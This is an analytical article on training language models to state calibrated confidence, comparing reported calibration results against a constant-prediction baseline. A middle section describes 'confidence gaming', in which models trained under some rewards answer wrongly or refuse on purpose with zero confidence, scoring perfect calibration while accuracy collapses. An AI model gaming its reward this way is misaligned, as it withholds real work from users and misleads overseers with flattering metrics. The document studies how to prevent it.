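The table shows results on 1,000 HotpotQA questions that include both paragraphs needed for the answer. The last two columns, the loss of the best constant prediction and the skill relative to it, are calculated from the reported accuracy and Brier loss.

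| Model or method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier loss | ECE | Best constant | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.239 | −121% |
| 1-or-0 reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.233 | −59% |
| with logarithmic classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.233 | 6% |
| with Brier classifier | 63.0% | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.233 | 6% |
| with linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.233 | −3% |
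| with answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.233 | −54% |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.235 | 11% |

RLCR reduces accuracy very little and has the lowest Brier loss and ECE. Using the answer's probability as the confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones slightly better than RLCR does, but these probabilities are so inflated that a constant prediction would have a much lower Brier loss.

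The figures for the model trained with the 1-or-0 reward match those of a model that always states a confidence of 1. This is consistent with the paper's histogram, in which almost all stated confidences are between 0.9 and 1.

### How much of the gain a constant would have brought

*Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an article from MIT EECS, at the researchers' university, reports that RLCR cut calibration error by up to 90%. The fall in ECE on HotpotQA, from 0.37 to 0.03, is consistent with that figure. But always stating the model's accuracy, 0.63, as its confidence would have cut the ECE to zero. The Brier loss fell by 0.16, from 0.37 to 0.21, and switching from always stating 1 to always stating 0.63 would have achieved about 0.14 of that reduction.

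RLCR's loss is 11% below the best constant's, a small but probably real improvement. The reported loss of 0.21 is rounded and could be anything from 0.205 to 0.215, which puts the improvement between 9% and 13%. Sampling error adds more uncertainty. The paper gives a 95% margin of 0.01 on the Brier loss, which widens the range to about 7% to 15% at the reported accuracy. RLCR's lead over the two classifiers is too large to be a rounding effect, but it could be due to the choice of test questions.

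Other evidence shows that the RLCR model does not give the same confidence every time. Its confidences cover the whole range, with many between 0.4 and 0.8, and the share of correct answers rises with them. Damani and colleagues also had the model answer each question several times and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. Averaged over seven datasets, this was more accurate than a plain majority vote. If the confidence had been constant, the two methods would have picked the same answers.

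RLCR has higher skill on test questions with missing paragraphs, as the variance formula would suggest. On 500 such held-out questions, it had an accuracy of 44.4%, an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier loss of 0.19. The best constant prediction would have a loss of 0.247, so RLCR's skill is 23%, about twice its skill when every question comes with its evidence.

The same kind of training can also end up no better than a constant prediction. In one comparison, a model already trained with the 1-or-0 reward was trained further with a Brier reward applied only to its analysis and confidence, not its answers. On HotpotQA it reached an accuracy of 62.0%, a Brier loss of 0.24 and an ECE of 0.08. Although the ECE was fairly low, the loss was about the same as that of the best constant, 0.236, and the AUROC was only 0.53. Another model, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, did similarly when trained with RLCR, with a loss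 of 0.24 against 0.237 for the constant and an AUROC of 0.58. Both rewards are strictly proper in the confidence, so the weak results must come from the training or from the information available to the models.

### The written analysis

Damani and colleagues tested whether the written analysis matters by telling the trained RLCR model to skip it and asking the model trained with the 1-or-0 reward to write one. The skill column is again calculated.

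| Model | Analysis | Accuracy | Tokens | Brier loss | ECE | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | yes | 62.1% | 249 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 11% |
| RLCR | no | 61.7% | 113 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 3% |
| 1-or-0 reward | yes | 62.3% | 224 | 0.35 | 0.34 | −49% |
| 1-or-0 reward | no | 63.0% | 92 | 0.37 | 0.37 | −59% |

Without the analysis, RLCR keeps much of its calibration benefit over the 1-or-0 reward, as the researchers conclude, but it loses most of its benefit over the best constant prediction. Because of rounding, the remaining skill over that constant could be anywhere from 1% to 5%. The model was trained with an analysis, so a model trained without one from the start might do better.

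A second experiment suggests that the analysis mainly makes existing information easier to use. The researchers trained some classifiers to predict correctness from the RLCR model's outputs, with the confidence removed, and others to predict it from the 1-or-0 model's outputs, which contain no analysis. At 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the classifiers given an analysis did better. At 7 billion, the two kinds did about equally well, so a large classifier apparently doesn't need the analysis to judge the solution.

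### Mathematics, one test set at a time

For the model trained on Big-Math, the paper's main table averages three test sets. RLCR has an average accuracy of 72.7% and a Brier loss of 0.17. The best constant for an accuracy of 72.7% has a loss of 0.198, which would give RLCR a skill of 14%. But the three sets differ greatly in difficulty, so a model could earn part of that by recognizing the set and stating one number for each. The appendix reports the sets separately, which allows a stricter calculation:

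| Test set | Accuracy | Brier loss | Best constant | Skill | Skill with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.8% | 0.23 | 0.240 | 4% | 23% |
| GSM8K | 89.6% | 0.10 | 0.093 | −7% | 8% |
| Big-Math | 68.7% | 0.18 | 0.215 | 16% | 28% |

The average loss of the three constants is 0.183, and RLCR's skill relative to that is 7%, half the first figure. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, RLCR does slightly worse than a constant, which is hard to beat when a model gets nine in ten questions right. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because RLCR's unrounded loss would be at least 0.095, above the constant's 0.093, but sampling error could.

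The last column is for a model that had a short warm-up before RLCR. The researchers found that a model trained with plain RLCR wrote generic analyses of mathematics problems, so they first fine-tuned the model on 500 of its own solutions, with analyses written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1. With this warm-up, the model did better than the constant prediction on all three sets. However, its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. Much of this drop came from stray numbers that the model put in the answer field, and adding one line to the prompt raised the accuracy to 49.8%.

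The separate classifiers also did better than plain RLCR on mathematics, with an average Brier loss of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.78, compared with an AUROC of 0.67 for plain RLCR. With the warm-up, RLCR about matched the classifiers without a second model, with a Brier loss of 0.14 and an AUROC of 0.78.

### New subjects

Averages mislead even more when the test questions come from subjects outside the training data. Over six such sets, the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA had an average accuracy of 56.2% and a Brier loss of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained with the 1-or-0 reward. A single constant of 0.562 would have a loss of 0.246, so RLCR appears to have a skill of 15%. Set by set, it beats the constant only once:

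| Test set | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier loss | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.238 |
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.106 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.079 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.243 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.248 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.118 |

Every AUROC is above 0.5, so the confidences still help separate right answers from wrong ones, but they are poorly calibrated. On SimpleQA, which asks obscure factual questions, the ECE is 0.34. So few of the answers are right that most of this error must be overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA the ECE is 0.30, and nearly all the answers are right, so most of the error must be underconfidence. The model trained with the 1-or-0 reward had a lower Brier loss on CommonsenseQA, 0.09, simply because it was always confident and the questions were easy.

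The comparison in the table is harsh, because the model has no advance information about its accuracy on a new subject. A fairer baseline might be a single constant carried over from training. Always stating 0.44, RLCR's accuracy on the altered HotpotQA questions, would give an average loss of 0.26 over the six sets, clearly worse than RLCR's 0.21. The model has learned something that transfers, though part of it may be only which subjects are hard.

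Wu and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with the reward they had derived. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, the trained model had an accuracy of 39.5% and a Brier loss of 0.161. The best constant prediction would have had a loss of 0.239, so the model's skill was 33%. GPT-5, which they prompted for a confidence but did not train, had a skill of 4% on the same problems. On SimpleQA, the trained model was right 5.8% of the time and had a Brier loss of 0.341, while a constant prediction of 0.058 would have had a loss of 0.055. The model's AUROC on SimpleQA was still 0.70.

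### Users who accept few errors

RLCR may be of little use to someone who tolerates very few errors, even where it beats a constant prediction. Rodriguez and Rohrbach retrained RLCR and measured the share of answers a user could accept, starting with the most confident, before more than 5% of the accepted answers were wrong. On mathematics, the share was 0.8%. A constant prediction would score zero on this measure unless the model was right at least 95% of the time.

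The threshold derivation suggests one reason. Only a twentieth of the evenly spread thresholds lie above 0.95, so distinctions among the most reliable answers have little effect on the reward. Suppose half of a group of answers have a 0.99 chance of being right and the other half 0.91. Stating these two numbers instead of 0.95 for every answer raises the average reward by only 0.0016. Rodriguez and Rohrbach also point to models' tendency to state round values such as 0.8 and 0.9. If 0.9 is the highest value a model states, and more than 5% of the answers with that value are wrong, no threshold can pick out a safe subset.

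The paper's method, CARE, compares each confidence with thresholds computed from a batch of answers and gives a bonus for varied confidence values. It raised the acceptable share on mathematics from 0.8% to 42.4%, with the same accuracy as RLCR.

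## When zero confidence on every question wins

RLCR rewards correct answers as well as accurate confidence. Under the Brier reward alone, −(c − y)², a model can earn the maximum of 0 on any question by answering wrongly on purpose and stating a confidence of 0. On the ten questions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, a model that does its best and states the true probabilities earns −0.15 on average, while one that writes nonsense and states 0 every time earns 0.

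This behavior is confidence gaming. It includes refusals such as "I don't know", because a program that compares answers with a reference marks refusals wrong.

The earlier result, that separate probabilities score better than a constant, assumes that the model's chances of success are fixed. Gaming changes those chances, so it doesn't contradict the result. If the model answers every question wrongly, its chance of success p is 0 on all of them, so p has no variance and a constant prediction of 0 is a perfect forecast.

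Damani and colleagues saw this happen when they took the model they had trained with the 1-or-0 reward and trained it further with only a Brier reward on its whole response. Its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 63% to 0. It gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its Brier loss and ECE were both a perfect 0.00.

### Conditions for a reward that resists gaming

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, study every reward that pays f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, where f and g are smooth functions of the stated confidence. For RLCR, f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c². The expected reward is

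E(c, p) = p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c).

They call a reward non-hackable if it has three properties:

- Interpretability: f rises with c, and g falls.
- Proper scoring: for every p, the expected reward is highest at c = p and nowhere else.
- Best effort: the expected reward for honest confidence, E(p, p), rises with p.

Best effort is the property that prevents gaming, because a model can always lower its own chance of success. If it has a 0.8 chance of answering correctly, it can write gibberish half the time and truthfully state a confidence of 0.4. This would increase its expected reward if E(p, p) were higher at 0.4 than at 0.8. The paper proves that interpretability follows from proper scoring, so it adds no further restriction.

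In a weaker version of the definition, ties are allowed. Theorem 1 states that a reward meets the weaker version exactly when

1. f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c for every c between 0 and 1 (call this common value h(c));
2. h(c) ≤ 0 for every c;
3. f(c) ≥ g(c) as c approaches 0.

If h(c) is strictly negative throughout, the reward meets the full definition.

The first condition comes from setting the derivative of the expected reward, p f′(c) + (1 − p) g′(c), to zero at c = p. Writing f′ and g′ in terms of h turns this derivative into (c − p)h(c). If h is negative, as the second condition requires, the expected reward rises until c reaches p and falls afterwards, so p is a maximum. The third condition concerns the derivative of E(p, p) with respect to p, which is f(p) − g(p). Since f rises and g falls, this difference is smallest near 0 and only needs to be checked there.

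So for a proper rule, we only need to check whether a right answer given with a confidence of 0 earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR passes with a tie, since both earn 0. The Brier reward alone fails because a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. The logarithmic rule also fails, since no finite bonus for correctness is enough. The 1-or-0 reward passes because a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, but its h is 0 everywhere, so it meets only the weaker definition.

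### How much weight the Brier loss can have

Suppose the reward is y − k(c − y)², where k is the weight on the Brier loss. The best expected reward on a question is

p − kp(1 − p).

The best expected reward has slope 1 − k + 2kp, which is 1 − k at p = 0. It therefore rises with p over the whole range from 0 to 1 only if k is at most 1.

At k = 2 the expression becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative for any p between 0 and 0.5. Giving up earns 0, so it gives a higher reward on every question that the model has less than an even chance of getting right. When p is between 0.25 and 0.5, a small improvement in p raises the reward, but giving up still earns more. For any k above 1, giving up is better when p is below 1 − 1/k, which is 0.2 for k = 1.25 and 0.75 for k = 4. With the logarithmic rule at a weight of 1, the threshold is about 0.65.

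On the ten questions, the best strategy at k = 2 is to try the easy questions and give up on the hard ones. The table uses expected frequencies:

| Strategy | Accuracy | Average reward | Brier loss | Skill | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try every question | 60% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 37.5% | 0.81 |
| Give up on hard questions | 45% | 0.36 | 0.045 | 82% | 0.95 |

Every measure of confidence improves, including skill over the best constant, because the model has made half of its outcomes certain. Only accuracy gets worse. Tan and colleagues warn that even accuracy may not reveal the problem if, during training, the model becomes more accurate on the questions it still tries.

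### Gaming on real questions

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with different rewards and sampled 16 answers to each test question. One of their datasets, HotpotQA-Modified, follows the RLCR recipe of removing paragraphs at random. "Easy" questions keep both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, "medium" ones keep one, and "hard" ones keep neither, so the model must answer those from memory. Accuracy on each group was:

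| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness − Brier loss (k = 1) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier loss (k = 2) | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness − logarithmic loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier reward alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With k = 1, which is RLCR's reward, accuracy is within a percentage point of the correctness-only result in every difficulty group. Doubling the weight on the Brier loss cuts accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions, by 44% on medium ones and by just over half on hard ones. The logarithmic version lowers accuracy more, as expected from its higher threshold for giving up. Under rewards that can be gamed, the model sometimes answers "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 by the end of training.

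The same two rewards had different effects on other datasets. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult math problems, both reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty. On BigMath, k = 2 had almost no effect, even on hard problems, which the model got right only 32% of the time. On the original HotpotQA, with no missing paragraphs, neither reward lowered accuracy by more than about one point.

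The paper leaves open when gaming occurs, but average accuracy may explain much of the pattern. If a model cannot tell which questions it is likely to get wrong, giving up on all of them increases its reward when its average accuracy is below the threshold. Under the correctness-only reward, the model got 39% to 53% right on the three difficulty levels of DeepMath-103K and averaged about 42% on HotpotQA-Modified. These averages are below both thresholds, 0.5 and 0.65. On BigMath and the original HotpotQA, it averaged about two thirds, just above both thresholds. Gaming would increase the reward on these datasets only if the model could identify the questions it was likely to get wrong.

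This cannot be the full explanation, because Damani and colleagues also trained a model on questions with missing paragraphs, using correctness minus logarithmic loss as the reward, and saw no gaming. Its accuracy on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs was 59.5%, versus 62.1% for RLCR. Their model was larger (7 billion parameters), and their training settings were different. They suggest that gaming depends on both the data and model size. A reward can therefore favor gaming without producing it in every run, so one run without gaming does not show that the reward is safe.

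### The toy arm task

Damani and colleagues also built a task in which the model would often be unsure. Each example has five "arms" with hidden probabilities that add up to 1. The model sees between zero and five random draws and has to predict which arm comes next, with a confidence. It may also answer −1, which is always wrong, with a confidence of 0. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 examples with each of two rewards:

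| Reward | Accuracy | Brier loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness − Brier loss (RLCR) | 34.4% | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Correctness − logarithmic loss | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model with the logarithmic reward answered −1 on nearly every example. If all combinations of arm probabilities are equally likely, this is the best strategy even when the evidence is as informative as possible. After five draws of the same arm, the chance that the next draw matches is (5 + 1)/(5 + 5) = 0.6, which is below the threshold of about 0.65.

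The model kept guessing under RLCR, but it is unclear whether its confidence beat a constant. At an accuracy of 34.4%, the best constant has a Brier loss of 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226. The model's loss of 0.22 is about 2.5% lower. Because that loss is rounded, the reduction could be anywhere from just above zero to nearly 5%, and sampling error could account for a lead this small.

We should expect low skill here because the draws contain little information. If all combinations are equally likely, a perfect forecaster would be right 33% of the time, and its probabilities would have a variance of only 0.0078 across examples, which limits skill to 3.5%. The model may therefore have learned most of what there was to learn, but the task is much better for detecting gaming than for showing an advantage over a constant prediction.

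### Remedy 1: enough reward for correctness

The simplest remedy is to keep k at or below 1. Even the logarithmic rule becomes safe if the model cannot state extreme confidences. Tan and colleagues had their model state a whole number n from 0 to 100 and converted it to (n + 0.5)/101, so the lowest possible confidence was 1/202. With a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, on the logarithmic loss, gaming could not increase the reward at any confidence the model could state. The model's accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the correctness-only result on all four datasets.

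The theorem assumes that the model states its true chance of success, which an overconfident model does not do. Under RLCR, a model that states confidence c when its chance of success is p has an expected reward of c(2p − c), which is negative whenever c is more than twice p. For example, a model that states 0.9 on questions it gets right 40% of the time earns −0.09 on average. Correcting its confidence to 0.4 would earn 0.16, but stating zero confidence would also be an improvement, since it earns 0, and the model might learn to do that first.

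This may help explain a poor result for another reward in the paper, Brier-log Hybrid, which gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It meets the full definition of non-hackable, yet on DeepMath-103K it reduced accuracy from 53% to 33% on easy problems, from 39% to 23% on medium ones and from 42% to 29% on hard ones. Its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. A model that states 0.95 and is right 40% of the time gets an average reward of about −0.85, compared with 0 for giving up.

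Non-hackable rewards also differ in which errors they penalize more. If p is 0.5, stating 0.7 or 0.3 instead lowers the expected reward by 0.04 under RLCR. Under the hybrid, stating 0.7 lowers it by 0.055 and stating 0.3 lowers it by 0.032, so a model unsure of its own accuracy does better to err on the low side. Tan and colleagues found that models tended to be less overconfident when trained with rewards like the hybrid than with rewards that penalize overconfidence less.

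### Remedy 2: train the confidence and leave the answer alone

If the confidence reward cannot influence the answer, then p is fixed and a strictly proper rule is enough. Damani and colleagues credit *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), by Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, with showing that a calibration reward can preserve accuracy if it applies only to the analysis and confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* used a logarithmic reward with a cap on extreme values. But Damani and colleagues also cite it as a source for the version that trains the whole response, so their account leaves unclear what it held fixed.

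Their own experiment isolates the effect by applying the Brier reward only to the analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62% instead of falling to 0, but, as described earlier, the resulting confidences were no better than the best constant. The answers receive no reward at this stage, so the model also has to learn to answer well beforehand.

### Remedy 3: separate credit for the answer and the confidence

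A model can also learn to answer correctly and to report accurate confidence at the same time if each part of its response receives its own reward. GRPO normally computes one advantage for a response and applies it to every token, so a good confidence score can reinforce a bad answer. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) instead computes one advantage from correctness for the solution and another from the Brier reward for the analysis and confidence, so answering wrongly never helps the solution's score.

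Choosing what to compare a confidence score with is difficult because the group average mixes responses with right and wrong answers, which have very different Brier rewards for the same stated confidence. The paper's preferred method compares right answers only with other right answers, and wrong answers only with other wrong ones.

In the earlier example with four responses, two are right and two are wrong, and each pair has confidences of 0.3 and 0.99. The advantages (without division by the standard deviation) are:

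| Response | For the solution | For the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.24 |
| Right, 0.99 | +0.5 | +0.24 |
| Wrong, 0.3 | −0.5 | +0.45 |
| Wrong, 0.99 | −0.5 | −0.45 |

Training now discourages the wrong answer at 0.3 but reinforces its low confidence, as it should. But if a group contains only one right answer, that answer has nothing to be compared with, so its confidence gets an advantage of zero. Pavlenko and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well when right or wrong answers are rare within a group.

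They tested the remedy with the logarithmic rule, which gives the strongest incentive for gaming. When they added the logarithmic reward to the correctness reward and used ordinary GRPO, training often ended in refusals. Asked to solve an equation in two positive integers, one model wrote that it did not recognize the equation, answered "Unable to determine" and stated a confidence of 0.001. With separate credit they saw no sign of gaming, and accuracy on MATH-500 reached 76.7% after 1,024 training steps. In one example, a model tried a geometry problem and answered 7/2, then reached 14/3 in its analysis and stated a confidence of 0.15, which is the intended behavior.

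With the Brier reward, where RLCR already removes the incentive to game, separate credit brought no clear improvement. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B after 512 steps of training on mathematics, with skill calculated from the reported accuracy and Brier loss:

| Test set | RLCR accuracy | RLCR skill | Separate-credit accuracy | Separate-credit skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.0% | 50% | 75.1% | 50% |
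| GSM8K | 88.9% | 24% | 89.7% | 21% |
| AIME 2023–25 | 9.4% | 39% | 9.5% | 26% |

Both methods clearly beat the best constant, even on problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition. RLCR's skill of 50% on MATH-500 is far above the 4% in Damani and colleagues' own run. The two teams used different training data and settings, and these differences evidently matter more here than whether a method uses one reward or two.

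The choice of comparison matters too. When Pavlenko and colleagues compared confidence scores with the average of the whole group, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 82.4% of the GSM8K problems right with a Brier loss of 0.146, slightly worse than the 0.145 that the best constant confidence would have had.

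## Qwen3-8B under RLCR: confidence that stays on a few values

Training may leave the model predicting a nearly constant confidence even when the reward has the right optimum and is hard to game. GRPO trains only on responses the model itself produces, so it can reinforce a confidence of 0.3 only if the model sometimes states 0.3.

Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models rarely state such low values. They sampled ten responses to each training question in DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, from the open-weight models Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Each model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses, and the models stated high confidence in wrong answers too.

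They then trained Qwen3-8B separately with RLCR and two related methods, CoCA and DCPO. Across the three runs, ECE fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14. But AUROC also fell, from just over 0.7 to between 0.64 and 0.68, so the models' confidence became less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. The models did vary their confidence, with the eight responses to a question containing at most about five different values on average.

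RLCR did better on the test benchmarks than in the training curves. Average AUROC over eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.72 to 0.82 after training, although three values still accounted for 68% of the stated confidences. The training procedure skips questions whose eight responses are all right or all wrong. If the researchers measured the training curves only on the remaining questions, the curves would leave out the questions whose answers are easiest to classify as right or wrong.

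Some benchmarks showed almost no gain. On MinervaMath, the trained model's AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.61 before training. Its accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower there than on MATH-500 (51.8% compared with 90.8%), but its mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower. The model trained with DCPO came even closer to a constant on DROP, a reading-comprehension test. Its accuracy was 83.5% and its ECE was only 0.02, but its AUROC was 0.59 and its skill over the best constant was 4%.

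### Why a rare confidence value spreads slowly

Wang and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives a possible reason. Suppose that, after writing an answer with a chance p of being right, the model chooses among a fixed list of confidence values. It states value cᵢ with probability πᵢ, which is proportional to exp(ηᵢ), where ηᵢ is a score called a logit. The expected Brier reward for stating cᵢ is

uᵢ = −p(1 − p) − (cᵢ − p)²,

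and the model's average reward J is the sum of πᵢuᵢ over all values. Raising ηᵢ slightly increases πᵢ at the rate πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and reduces every other πⱼ at the rate πᵢπⱼ. The average reward therefore changes at the rate

∂J/∂ηᵢ = πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)uᵢ − πᵢ × (sum of πⱼuⱼ over the other values)
= πᵢ(uᵢ − J).

Training pushes the model toward or away from a confidence value with a strength equal to the value's advantage over the average reward, multiplied by how often the model states it. RLCR's correctness term cancels out of this advantage because the model writes its answer before stating its confidence.

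Take a question with p = 0.3 and a model that nearly always states 0.9:

| Stated confidence | Expected reward | Probability | Gradient | Gradient if all three were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.57 | 95% | −0.014 | −0.07 |
| 0.6 | −0.30 | 4% | +0.010 | +0.02 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 1% | +0.003 | +0.05 |

The value 0.3 is the best of the three, but its gradient is about a third of the gradient on 0.6 and a fourteenth of what it would be if all three were equally likely. With eight responses per question, only 8% of groups contain 0.3. More generally, if the model states one value with probability 1 − ε, the absolute gradients on all the logits sum to at most 2ε.

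Under the proposition, learning is slow but the optimum is unchanged. The gradient on 0.3 is positive and grows as 0.3 becomes more common, so the model could learn to state 0.3 in a long enough run. Wang and colleagues' runs lasted 160 steps. The proposition also gives each context its own logits, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all questions, so learning to state 0.3 on one question might make that value more likely on others.

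### What it costs to have no value near p

Proposition 2 concerns the loss that results. If C is the confidence that the model happens to state, its expected Brier loss on the question is p(1 − p) plus the average of (C − p)². Let m be the probability that C lies within a distance δ of p. The rest of the time the squared distance is at least δ², so

expected Brier loss ≥ p(1 − p) + δ²(1 − m).

In the example, only the confidence values 0.3 and 0.6 are within 0.6 of p, so the bound with δ = 0.6 is 0.21 + 0.36 × 0.95 = 0.552. The actual loss is 0.556, compared with 0.21 for a model that always states 0.3.

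Using only a few values adds little to a model's loss if those values are close to its probabilities of being correct. A model limited to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 can always get within 0.05 of p, which adds at most 0.0025 to its loss. For the ten questions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, two values are enough. Wang and colleagues' comparison of formats also suggests that a fine scale matters little. With their remedy, described next, RLCR reached an average AUROC on mathematics of 0.863 when the model could state confidence in steps of 0.01, 0.861 with steps of 0.05, 0.841 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.796 with the words "low", "medium" and "high".

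### CalibSFT: a wider range before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning:

1. The base model answers each of 36,915 training questions 50 times. Let q be the share of right answers to a question, and let z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
2. Each response gets the confidence target λq + (1 − λ)z, with λ = 0.5. If q is 0.3, right answers get a target of 0.65 and wrong ones 0.15.
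3. The researchers draw the same number of responses, 349, for each of the 100 possible targets. Without this balancing, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1, because the model gets many questions always right or always wrong.
4. The model learns to state the targets on all these responses, but learns the reasoning and answers only from the right ones, so that it does not imitate mistakes.
5. Reinforcement learning then starts from this model, with its usual reward.

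The mixed target has the same mean as the outcome, which in the example is 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.3. The mean of a set of targets is the number with the smallest average squared distance from them, so the optimum for each question stays the same. To extend this to every strictly proper loss ℓ, the paper defines the loss for a fractional target t as tℓ(c, 1) + (1 − t)ℓ(c, 0). This is linear in t, so only the mean of t affects the expected loss. The mixed target also has about 27% of the outcome's variance, so it is less noisy. In a smaller comparison, fine-tuning on mixed targets gave an AUROC of 0.80 on mathematics, compared with 0.73 for q alone and 0.68 for z alone.

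This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the mixed target pulls confidence toward q even when the model can tell its right answers to a question from its wrong ones. For example, when q = 0.3, an answer with a 0.9 chance of being right has an average target of only about 0.61. Fan and colleagues, who use the same form of target, calculate how much Brier loss this adds. With Wang and colleagues' settings, the added loss is 24% of the variance in the chance of success among answers to the same question.

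The fine-tuning also raises the probability of the target's digits rather than minimizing a squared error, which teaches the model to reproduce the distribution of targets. A model that could not tell its answers apart would ideally learn to state 0.65 on 30% of them and 0.15 on the other 70%. These values have the right mean, but their random variation adds 0.0525 to the Brier loss.

Balancing also changes the average target. For questions with q = 0.9, right answers have a target of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.45. The balanced set has equal numbers of each, so the average target is 0.70 instead of 0.9. This may explain why the fine-tuned model had an ECE of 0.31 on GSM8K before reinforcement learning, even though it got 94.6% of the problems right. Most of that error must be underconfidence. After RLCR, the ECE was 0.03.

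### Results with and without CalibSFT

The table gives averages over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight benchmarks on other subjects. The last two columns are calculated from the reported figures, using the best constant for each benchmark separately.

| Benchmarks | Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier loss | ECE | Best constants | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | None | 59.3% | 0.72 | 0.332 | 0.34 | 0.204 | −63% |
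| Mathematics | CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.80 | 0.173 | 0.14 | 0.203 | 15% |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 65.3% | 0.82 | 0.144 | 0.14 | 0.194 | 26% |
| Mathematics | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.86 | 0.128 | 0.09 | 0.193 | 34% |
| Other subjects | None | 45.4% | 0.66 | 0.452 | 0.47 | 0.204 | −121% |
| Other subjects | CalibSFT | 46.4% | 0.61 | 0.292 | 0.25 | 0.205 | −42% |
| Other subjects | RLCR | 44.0% | 0.69 | 0.311 | 0.31 | 0.203 | −53% |
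| Other subjects | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 45.7% | 0.71 | 0.232 | 0.18 | 0.206 | −13% |

RLCR alone clearly beats the constants on mathematics, so a model that relies on a few values can still do much better than a constant. But this average covers benchmarks with very different results. RLCR's skill is 45% on the 2024 AIME but only 3% on GSM8K.

Starting RLCR from CalibSFT improved accuracy, AUROC, Brier loss, ECE and skill on both groups of benchmarks. CalibSFT without RLCR slightly lowered accuracy on mathematics and reduced AUROC on other subjects. On MinervaMath, starting from CalibSFT raised RLCR's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.73 and cut its ECE from 0.23 to 0.12. The share of responses with one of the three most common confidence values fell from 68% to 21%. Repeating the RLCR comparison with three random seeds gave nearly the same results. Wang and colleagues could guarantee an error rate of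 at most 10% on 63% of the mathematics answers, up from 31%.

Ranking sometimes improved while the loss got worse. On DROP, starting from CalibSFT raised DCPO's AUROC from 0.59 to 0.76, but it also raised the Brier loss from 0.133 to 0.165 and lowered skill from 4% to −5%.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the wider range of values. CalibSFT gives the model extra training on graded answers, and sampling those answers took about 147 GPU-hours, more than the 127 for an RLCR run of 200 steps. In an ablation before reinforcement learning, balancing the targets increased the effective number of confidence values (a measure that gives little weight to rare ones) from 3 to 30, but the Brier loss rose from 0.166 to 0.173 and AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.80.

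### Using the model's probabilities instead of a sampled number

*ConfTuner* avoids depending on which confidence the model happens to state. Its loss adds up the squared errors of all the values on the list, weighted by the model's probability for each:

ℓ = sum of πᵢ(y − cᵢ)².

Suppose the model in the earlier example gives a wrong answer and states 0.9. Under RLCR, that response gives information only about 0.9. *ConfTuner*'s loss also includes 0.6 and 0.3, and a training step raises the logits of both. Using all the values removes the randomness from sampling one. However, the push on each logit is πᵢ(ℓ − (y − cᵢ)²), and the factor πᵢ means that a value the model rarely states still gets only a small push. Averaged over right and wrong outcomes, the push equals the gradient in Proposition 1.

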